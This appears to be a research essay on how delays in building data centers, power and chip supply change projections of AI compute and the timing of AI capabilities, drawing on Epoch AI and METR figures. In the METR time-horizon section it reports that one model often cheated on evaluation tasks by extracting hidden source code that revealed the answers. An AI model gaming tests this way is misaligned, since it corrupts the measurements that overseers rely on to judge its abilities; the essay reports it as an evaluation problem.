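Efficiency gains spread fastest when they fit existing infrastructure. Phone companies could upgrade a cable without moving it, and cloud companies could replace an old server with a more efficient one in the same spot. Factory owners could install an electric motor just as easily, but most of its benefit depended on rearranging the factory. The same chip can therefore have a short lag in a data hall that already has liquid cooling and a long lag in one that needs rebuilding.

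The number of parties that must agree also affects the delay, especially if each can refuse. The company could add a new server without outside approval. A solar plant needs the agreement of a grid operator, a local government and landowners, while SunZia needed that of two states, several federal agencies and the military. Governments can shorten some waits without removing anyone's right to object, as in Texas, where connection rules let a project start before every upgrade is complete.

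Old equipment also matters less when total capacity is growing fast, because new equipment can make up half of the total once capacity has doubled. That doubling took American factories about ten years after 1899. AI data centers, at their estimated growth of 1.75 times a year, would double in about 15 months. Fast growth therefore protects AI computing from the kind of delay the electric motor faced, but only while companies can keep finding sites and power.

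### How far the cases support two to three years

Famous delays are a biased sample. David chose electricity because its slow spread could explain the puzzle about computers, and SunZia made the news partly because it had taken almost two decades. Few people write histories of equipment that arrived on time and worked. Studying only completed projects creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that waited for years and then failed.

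A list made before anyone knows the outcomes is a better guide. In 2011, the Obama administration chose SunZia and six other power lines for faster federal coordination. Two of the others, one in Pennsylvania and New Jersey and one in Minnesota and Wisconsin, were operating by the end of 2016. An Oregon utility shelved another in 2013. SunZia was therefore an unusually slow success, even among large lines chosen for federal help. The Berkeley Lab data are even less selective, because they cover grid operators and utilities with about 97% of US generating capacity.

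Data centers in the 2010s provide the best support for a lag of two to three years, which is roughly what ordinary server replacement would produce. Wind and solar plants also fit that range for much of the period from 2008 to 2015, but their median lag has since risen to about five years. Once its permits were in place, SunZia took just under three years to build, about as long as a slow data center project.

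A lag of two to three years is therefore a reasonable assumption for a site that already has its permits and a source of power. Software and chips going into finished buildings take less time, while a project that must first wait for a new transmission line takes longer. Of the five cases, only wind and solar have measurements showing that the lag kept growing, mainly because of the same grid that many AI data centers now depend on.

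## How a lag of two to three years changes projected compute

A lag of two to three years makes some projections of compute capacity 5 to 12 times too high and has no effect on others. The effect depends on what the forecaster measured and whether the lag is getting longer.

### When the lag stays the same length

Suppose companies commit to more and more capacity, and each addition enters service L years later. The capacity in use at time t is then

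K(t) = K0 · exp(g(t − L))

K0 is the capacity committed to at time zero, and g is the continuous growth rate. The examples assume capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, Epoch AI's growth rate for the IT power of the largest single site, so g = ln 2.3 = 0.83.

The lag L reduces capacity K by the same factor, exp(−gL), at every date, so capacity grows as fast as it would without the lag. A forecast that extends the trend in capacity in use therefore already includes the lag, and delaying that forecast by another two or three years would count the lag twice.

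A forecaster who counts commitments as working machines will project too much compute by a factor of exp(gL), where g is the continuous annual growth rate and L is the lag in years. If capacity grows 2.3 times a year, that factor is 2.3² = 5.3 for a two-year lag and 2.3³ = 12.2 for a three-year lag. If capacity triples every year, the factors are 9 and 27.

Many forecasts start from an intermediate stage, such as chip sales or construction. These forecasts need correcting only for the wait remaining after that stage. The table uses the waits estimated in earlier sections and growth of 2.3 times a year.

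| What the forecaster counts | Remaining wait | Overestimate if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in operation | None | None |
| Chips sold | 3–6 months | 1.2–1.5 times |
| Buildings with a first structure up | 14 months | 2.6 times |
| Sites with permits, power and equipment on order | 18–24 months | 3.5–5.3 times |
| New applications for a US grid connection | About 4 years | 28 times |

The error in the last row would be larger in practice, because many applicants never build. The row for chip sales roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, when counting every chip sold as capacity would have overstated the total by a factor of 1.25 to 1.7.

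A constant lag also delays the effect of any change in investment. If companies sharply cut the growth of their commitments in 2027, capacity would keep growing at the old rate until 2029 under a two-year lag. With a lag of two to three years, growth in 2026 mostly reflects decisions companies made in 2023 and 2024.

### When the lag is growing

If L changes over time, the growth rate of capacity becomes

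g(1 − dL/dt)

If the lag rises from one year to three over four years, it grows by half a year per year, which halves the growth rate of deployed compute from 0.83 to 0.42. Deployed compute then grows √2.3-fold a year, or about 1.5-fold, instead of 2.3-fold. The table shows an industry whose commitments start at 100 units and keep growing 2.3-fold a year.

| Year | Committed | In use, lag always 2 years | In use, lag rising from 1 to 3 years |
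|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 19 | 43 |
| 1 | 230 | 43 | 66 |
| 2 | 529 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,217 | 230 | 152 |
| 4 | 2,798 | 529 | 230 |

Capacity grows 28-fold in four years if the lag is constant, the same as commitments, but only 5.3-fold if the lag grows. Extending the earlier trend from 43 units would give a forecast of 1,217 in year 4, which is 5.3 times the capacity under the growing lag. If the lag then stays at three years, growth returns to 2.3 times a year, but capacity remains two years behind the old trend.

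The total increase in the lag determines how far capacity falls behind its old trend, and the speed of the increase determines how much growth slows. If the lag rises from two years to three over four years, capacity grows 1.9-fold a year during the rise. If the same rise takes ten years, capacity grows 2.1-fold a year. In both cases capacity ends up one year behind the old trend. A shrinking lag speeds up growth, so a fall from three years to one over four years would raise it to 3.5-fold a year.

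The formula can also be used to check claims about longer waits. Lovely's figure for the average US wait to get power to a data center has risen by about 0.7 years per year since 2022. If all AI capacity had faced that increase, companies would have had to raise their commitments about 14-fold a year for capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. The big cloud companies' capital spending has grown by only about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Most AI capacity must therefore have avoided the longer wait, for example because its owners had secured power earlier or generated their own.

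### A model in which bigger projects take longer

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that the lag will grow because AI companies need ever larger projects. They measure lead time from the planning of a new AI model to its release. A company that needs few chips can rent them within days, but one that needs far more has to wait for buildings, power plants and eventually new chip factories.

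| Main constraint | One company's investment in computing | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Greatly expanding an existing chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

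From these figures, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. A straight line through the middle of each range, leaving out rented GPUs, gives a similar 1.2 years. That estimate depends quite heavily on the row for the new chip plant, without which the slope falls to 0.8 years.

That row is also the hardest to apply to a single company, because a chip plant serves many customers and TSMC starts building plants based on its own forecasts. When a company places a $300 billion order, the plant it needs might already be half finished. But the company would have to share the plant's output with competitors, so a shortage could begin before any one company reaches $300 billion.

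A company can start its next project before the last one opens, so longer lead times alone would not necessarily cause repeated delays. But Edelman and Ho argue that scaling up a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times more, and nobody knows what the returns would be. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to fund a smaller expansion, wait for its products to earn money, and then decide whether to continue. If each expansion takes longer to build, investors must also wait longer to see those earnings.

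With these assumptions, Edelman and Ho move the date of a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

### Reproducing the five-year delay

The earlier date follows from Edelman and Ho's estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing equipment was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which takes ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years. Counting from mid-2025, the company would reach $1 trillion in late 2030.

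The later date, 2035, is harder to explain. A 67-fold increase is about 1.8 tenfold steps (log10 67). If each step adds a year to the lead time, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives 1.8 years late, in the second half of 2032. Growth would fall from 2.2 times a year to 1.8, but a delay to 2035 requires average growth below 1.6 times a year.

Edelman and Ho explain that the delays "accumulate", but they don't give a formula. One interpretation follows from their argument about investors. Suppose a company expands in yearly rounds of 2.2 times each, and investors fund each round only after the previous one has paid off. The extra lead time then delays every round, and the delays add up. Each round increases the scale by about a third of a tenfold step, so its lead time is about four months longer than that of the round before:

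- The first round has no extra delay.
- The next four take about 4, 8, 12 and 16 months longer than they otherwise would.
- The company reaches $1 trillion a third of the way through the sixth round, which adds another 7 months.

The total is 4.0 years, so the cluster arrives in late 2034. This assumes each round takes the lead time for the scale at which it starts. If each round instead takes the lead time for the scale it is building toward, the total is 5.8 years and the cluster arrives in the second half of 2036. The published date of 2035 falls between these dates.

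This doesn't settle how the article's calculation was done. In the article's own example, investors pause after each tenfold increase, not every year. With pauses at that interval, the same method gives a delay of only 0.8 to 2.6 years. With pauses every six months, it gives about 9 to 11 years. The result depends on how often investors pause, and the article has no data on that.

The increase in lead time is also uncertain. Edelman and Ho consider it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months instead of eight, though they use a full year in the rest of the article. The table shows the delay to a trillion-dollar cluster in each case.

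| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if it counts once | Delay with tenfold rounds | Delay with yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 0.3–0.9 years | 1.3–1.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 0.5–1.8 years | 2.7–3.9 years |
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 0.8–2.6 years | 4.0–5.8 years |

The delay therefore reaches about five years only if lead times match the highest estimate and investors wait for results every year. If investors commit to new projects without waiting, it is two years at most.

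### Growth in 2026

The slowdown had not appeared in AI companies' spending by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Edelman and Ho had assumed that OpenAI's would grow 2.2 times a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

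Faster growth changes the projected date for reaching $1 trillion of equipment about as much as longer lead times do. If OpenAI's stock tripled every year from $15 billion in mid-2025, it would reach $1 trillion in spring 2029. Adding 1.8 years for longer lead times would move that to early 2031, close to the date Edelman and Ho gave for growth without delay.

Sales of AI chips are less clear evidence. The computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. But 2023 was exceptional, because companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Broadcom, an Nvidia rival that helps make Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter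 of 2026, twice as much as in the second, Epoch AI reported.

The largest sites have also kept growing, but the plans for 2028 fall below the past trend. The table shows Epoch AI's records for IT power and their dates, including records planned as of September 2026.

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 |
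| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 |

From June 2026 to May 2028, the record would grow only 1.6-fold a year. At the earlier rate of 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 4,600 megawatts, twice the most anyone plans to have at one site by then. If a longer lag explained the whole difference, the lag would be growing by more than five months a year, about as fast as in the projection of a trillion-dollar cluster by 2035.

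Another possible explanation is that companies are spreading their capacity over several sites, because a single location rarely has 4,600 megawatts of power available. Total capacity could then keep growing quickly while the largest site falls behind its trend. A less likely explanation is that Epoch AI's list leaves out some sites that will open in 2028, since it includes a planned site only once construction has started. A 4,600-megawatt site would be very unlikely to open by May 2028 if construction hadn't started by late 2026, since even Colossus 2 probably took about 17 months to reach its first gigawatt.

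Actual lead times have been close to those in the model or shorter. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the IT power of OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 megawatts in November. Adding the 40% that Epoch AI usually includes for cooling and other overhead brings the total to about 1.15 gigawatts, so the site's two-year plan to reach 1.2 gigawatts was nearly on schedule. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030, but it is now due in January 2028.

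Planned dates can slip, however. The same ranking lists OpenAI's New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, as reaching 1,750 megawatts in 2028, although the site still had no air permit or gas pipeline in December 2026.

OpenAI's plans imply a mild slowdown in the growth of its power capacity. That capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. Either a lag that grows by two months a year or tighter budgets would produce this slowdown.

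A larger slowdown could still come later. Most of the sites that opened in 2026 fall within the model's range of one to three years, and companies planned them before the article appeared. In the model, lead times rise steeply for projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and no single company has yet completed one of that size.

### Investors who commit before the returns are in

The model's five-year delay depends on investors waiting for results, but in 2026 many didn't wait. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

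About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders have already committed the full amount and release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The stages depend on the delivery of chips, not on evidence of profits, so they differ from the cautious, step-by-step investment in the model.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Lenders provided this money before construction began, based on the rent the finished buildings should earn. Several developers are building the sites at the same time, so a delay at one doesn't hold up the others.

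The lenders took the risk into account. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data center rents. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's support, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Part of that difference is because the lenders without support are also repaid last. Still, the larger companies' guarantees evidently made it easier to borrow before the returns were known.

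Investors can also learn whether AI makes money from sales of existing models, without waiting for a new data center. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Such figures come out every few months, though they don't prove that a cluster ten times larger would pay off.

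Large cloud companies have kept to their spending trend too. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected in February, and on that trend they will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Companies could delay investment more often as their spending grows. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend more on lenders, who can stop lending if revenue disappoints. A pause in investment would reduce new commitments immediately but would not reduce computing capacity until two or three years later.

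### Growing by taking a larger share

Leading AI companies can grow faster than the world's capacity for a while by taking over chips that others use now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

| Company or division | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
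| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |
| Total | 6.13 million |

That is 38% of the world's capacity in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and 51% if they take two. Epoch AI thinks the share is more likely to be less than half. Other capacity goes to smaller AI companies, scientific models, and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

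OpenAI and Anthropic are growing fastest. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which the two companies together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so they could keep up this pace for ln 4 / ln(4/3) = 4.8 years before their share reaches 80%.

A growing lag would use up this room much faster. If the lag lengthened by half a year every year, the world's capacity would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year instead of 3. The two companies would then reach 80% in 20 months if they still quadrupled their capacity every year. So the leading companies might not slow down until a year or two after the industry did, and their slowdown would then be abrupt.

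The companies would meet resistance well before 80%. Google and Meta need many of their chips for their own products, and cloud companies have long contracts with other customers. Leading AI companies also compete with one another for chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but they came from SpaceX, so the five companies' combined total did not change.

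A company can also move chips from one task to another. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Edelman and Ho expected that companies could keep increasing the computation in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their computing. This option has become more expensive because a chip used for training can't serve paying customers.

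Once leading companies can no longer increase their share of total production, their growth will depend on how fast production grows. For their capacity to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Capacity would still grow without that acceleration, because even constant spending adds new chips every year and the chips keep improving.

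### Physical limits before 2030

Delays in individual projects could matter less if total energy and chip production can still grow substantially. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that limits on energy and chip production are unlikely to stop the growth of the largest training runs before 2030. This assumes that companies keep investing, which the researchers consider uncertain.

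Bengio and colleagues give two figures, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold, for how much further the computation used in these training runs could grow by 2030. At the historical rate of about fivefold a year, these equal three and five years of growth. Moving the starting point by two years therefore changes the projection 25-fold, so a forecaster needs to know whether the first year in a series is when a company ordered the chips, started training or released the model.

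They expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. Planned US power projects, combined with links between data centers in different regions, are probably enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. The largest site planned for 2028 has 2.3 gigawatts, so a run near 16 gigawatts would almost certainly have to use several sites.

The estimate for chips leaves a wider margin. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found manufacturers could make enough chips by 2030 for a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's. The current trend requires a 10,000-fold increase, so chip supply could be as low as a tenth of that estimate without limiting the trend.

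If the supply of computing power for training grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, an unexpected two-year delay would reduce the amount available in 2030 by a factor of 6.3. That is within the tenfold margin, so the trend could still continue, though only narrowly. A three-year delay would reduce the amount by a factor of 15.6, and the largest run in 2030 would be about a third smaller than the trend implies. Delays the study already allowed for do not count against the margin.

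## How a compute lag changes the projected dates of AI capabilities

If companies receive new computing capacity two years late, AI capabilities might arrive anywhere from about six months to the full two years late. Better algorithms can make up for part of the missing capacity, so the delay depends mainly on whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI capability use the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

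P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, since the people METR timed were new to the projects.

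The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but grew at the same pace. METR added longer tasks in January 2026 and found a similar doubling time for the whole period, but a doubling time of only 131 days for models released since 2023 (METR, 2026).

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
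|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Over 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

The later figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol has three values because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours by counting those attempts as failures, 71 by leaving them out and more than 270 by counting them as successes, and considers none of the three reliable. Depending on the scoring, the model's horizon ranges from almost four doublings below one month of work (about 167 hours) to above it.

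METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

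Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### A model in which capability follows compute

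Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons. Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(AC)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so forecasters call the product AC "effective compute". The second part describes how algorithms improve. Researchers test ideas in experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and the growth rate of A is

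g_A = constant × E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress. A larger A slows it down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λg_E = βg_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) g_E

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at

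g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A) = γ(1 + λ/β) g

Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that implies γ was also constant, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. With these values, ten times as much compute for research and training lengthens the time horizon nearly eightfold.

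The researchers tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mainly from compute. If γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained most of the variation across 30 data points (R² = 0.906). Adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data raised R² to 0.949.

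This supports the first part of the model, although the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. It doesn't test the second part, which assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. That assumption produces much of the delay and is more disputed than the first part.

### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which imply that compute will grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

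A milestone slips further the later it would have arrived. Suppose growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate, and a milestone would otherwise have come x years after that. It now takes x/s years, so the delay is

x(1/s − 1)

If the growth rate halves, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins comes one year late, and one due after three years comes three years late. The 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, so at a seven-month doubling time it would reach one month about 16 months after the 50% horizon does. All of those 16 months fall in the slowdown. The published delays of four and seven years fit a drop to roughly 30% of the old growth rate, which stretches 16 months to more than four years.

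The delays would be longer if additional compute became less effective as models grow. The Llama and Qwen results provide weak evidence of this. Allowing for it increased the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

### The forecast and the data from 2026

Capabilities have so far arrived ahead of the forecast. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to about five hours by February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

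Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. AI would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in spring 2028 if each takes seven months. In Whitfill and colleagues' scenario, compute growth has barely begun to slow by then, so the slowdown would hardly delay this milestone. Their date of 2033 therefore looks much too late for METR's type of task, even if their model is correct. Longer tasks could still face the delays it predicts.

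AI has further to go on everyday research work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% time horizon at slightly under three hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach one month in early 2030, about two years after the projected slowdown in compute. The same lag could therefore have almost no effect on when AI reaches a benchmark milestone but delay the equivalent milestone in real work by years.

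How fast AI is improving at real work is also disputed. The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's data predicted. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. It more than doubled in seven months, since agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher share than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. However, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary, notes OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

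### When algorithms improve independently

Now suppose that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Let c and a be the continuous growth rates of compute and algorithms, so effective compute normally grows at c + a. If compute stalls for L years, effective compute grows only at a during that time and ends up cL behind its old path. When compute starts growing again, effective compute returns to its old growth rate but stays behind. It reaches each later milestone late by

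delay = cL / (c + a)

If compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3.5 times a year, then c = ln 5 = 1.61 and a = ln 3.5 = 1.25. A stall of two to three years in compute growth then delays later milestones by about 1.1 to 1.7 years. These numbers are illustrative. The factor of 3.5 is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

| Algorithmic improvement during and after the stall | Delay from a 2-year stall | Delay from a 3-year stall |
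|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 2 times a year | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 12 times a year | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 37 times a year | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues' model comes close to the first row, because algorithms soon slow down when researchers get no additional compute for experiments.

A constant lag causes no further delay, but a lag that grows from one year to three delays later milestones as much as a two-year stall does. The table overstates the delay for milestones that arrive during a stall. For example, a milestone due six months after the stall began would come about eight months late if algorithms improved by a factor of 3.5 a year.

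### Whether software can advance without new chips

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. If they speed up algorithmic progress enough, a shortage of chips might hardly matter. The extreme case is a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this by assumption.

The best evidence that AI can speed up its own development comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own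 index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. OpenAI's figures also suggest a milder change. On its version of a similar index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024.

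Doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. With the growth rates used above, the rate of algorithmic progress, a, would have to rise from 1.25 to 4.1, a factor of 3.3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a factor of 2 to 3 to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10-fold, because researchers who progress faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in informal polls, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

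If algorithms kept improving that fast through a two-year stall in compute, the stall would delay later milestones by less than seven months.

However, Anthropic's speed-up happened while its supply of compute was growing quickly, so it doesn't show that algorithms could advance as fast on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers still need chips to test which ideas work and to run the AI agents that help them. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute speeds up research by allowing more experiments at once and by running more AI researchers.

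OpenAI surveyed 101 of its research employees about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Their willingness to give up a larger share of staff than of compute suggests that compute is the tighter constraint.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of their model that includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI grows 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. If AI raised effective labor tenfold every year, the same formula would give a reduction of about 30%, assuming compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. More labor therefore reduces the effect of slower compute growth but doesn't eliminate it.

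Chinese AI companies provide a rough test, because US export controls have kept them short of chips. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If Chinese companies could copy every American algorithm, this disadvantage alone would put them about 9 months behind (ln 9 / (c + a) = 0.77 years). If they had to develop their algorithms on their own chips, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the gap would be about 16 months (ln 9 / c = 1.37 years).

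ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Both figures are about three months below the calculated ones, which is surprisingly close for such a simple model. This weakly suggests that scarce chips slow down algorithms as well as training. The evidence is limited because the ninefold ratio compares countries rather than their leading companies, and nobody has observed China working alone.

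METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, though it was not confident about this. A compute lag of two to three years would mostly take effect after that.

### Why a training delay costs so little

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

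The estimate is so low because Anthropic keeps its chips and its research continues. During the six weeks, researchers can run experiments and improve their training methods, so the delayed model should be better than one trained on time. A compute lag leaves the company with fewer chips, which reduces its capacity for experiments, training and serving customers. Under the formula for a stall, six weeks without growth in compute would postpone later capabilities by about 24 days, roughly ten times the estimate for a delayed training run.

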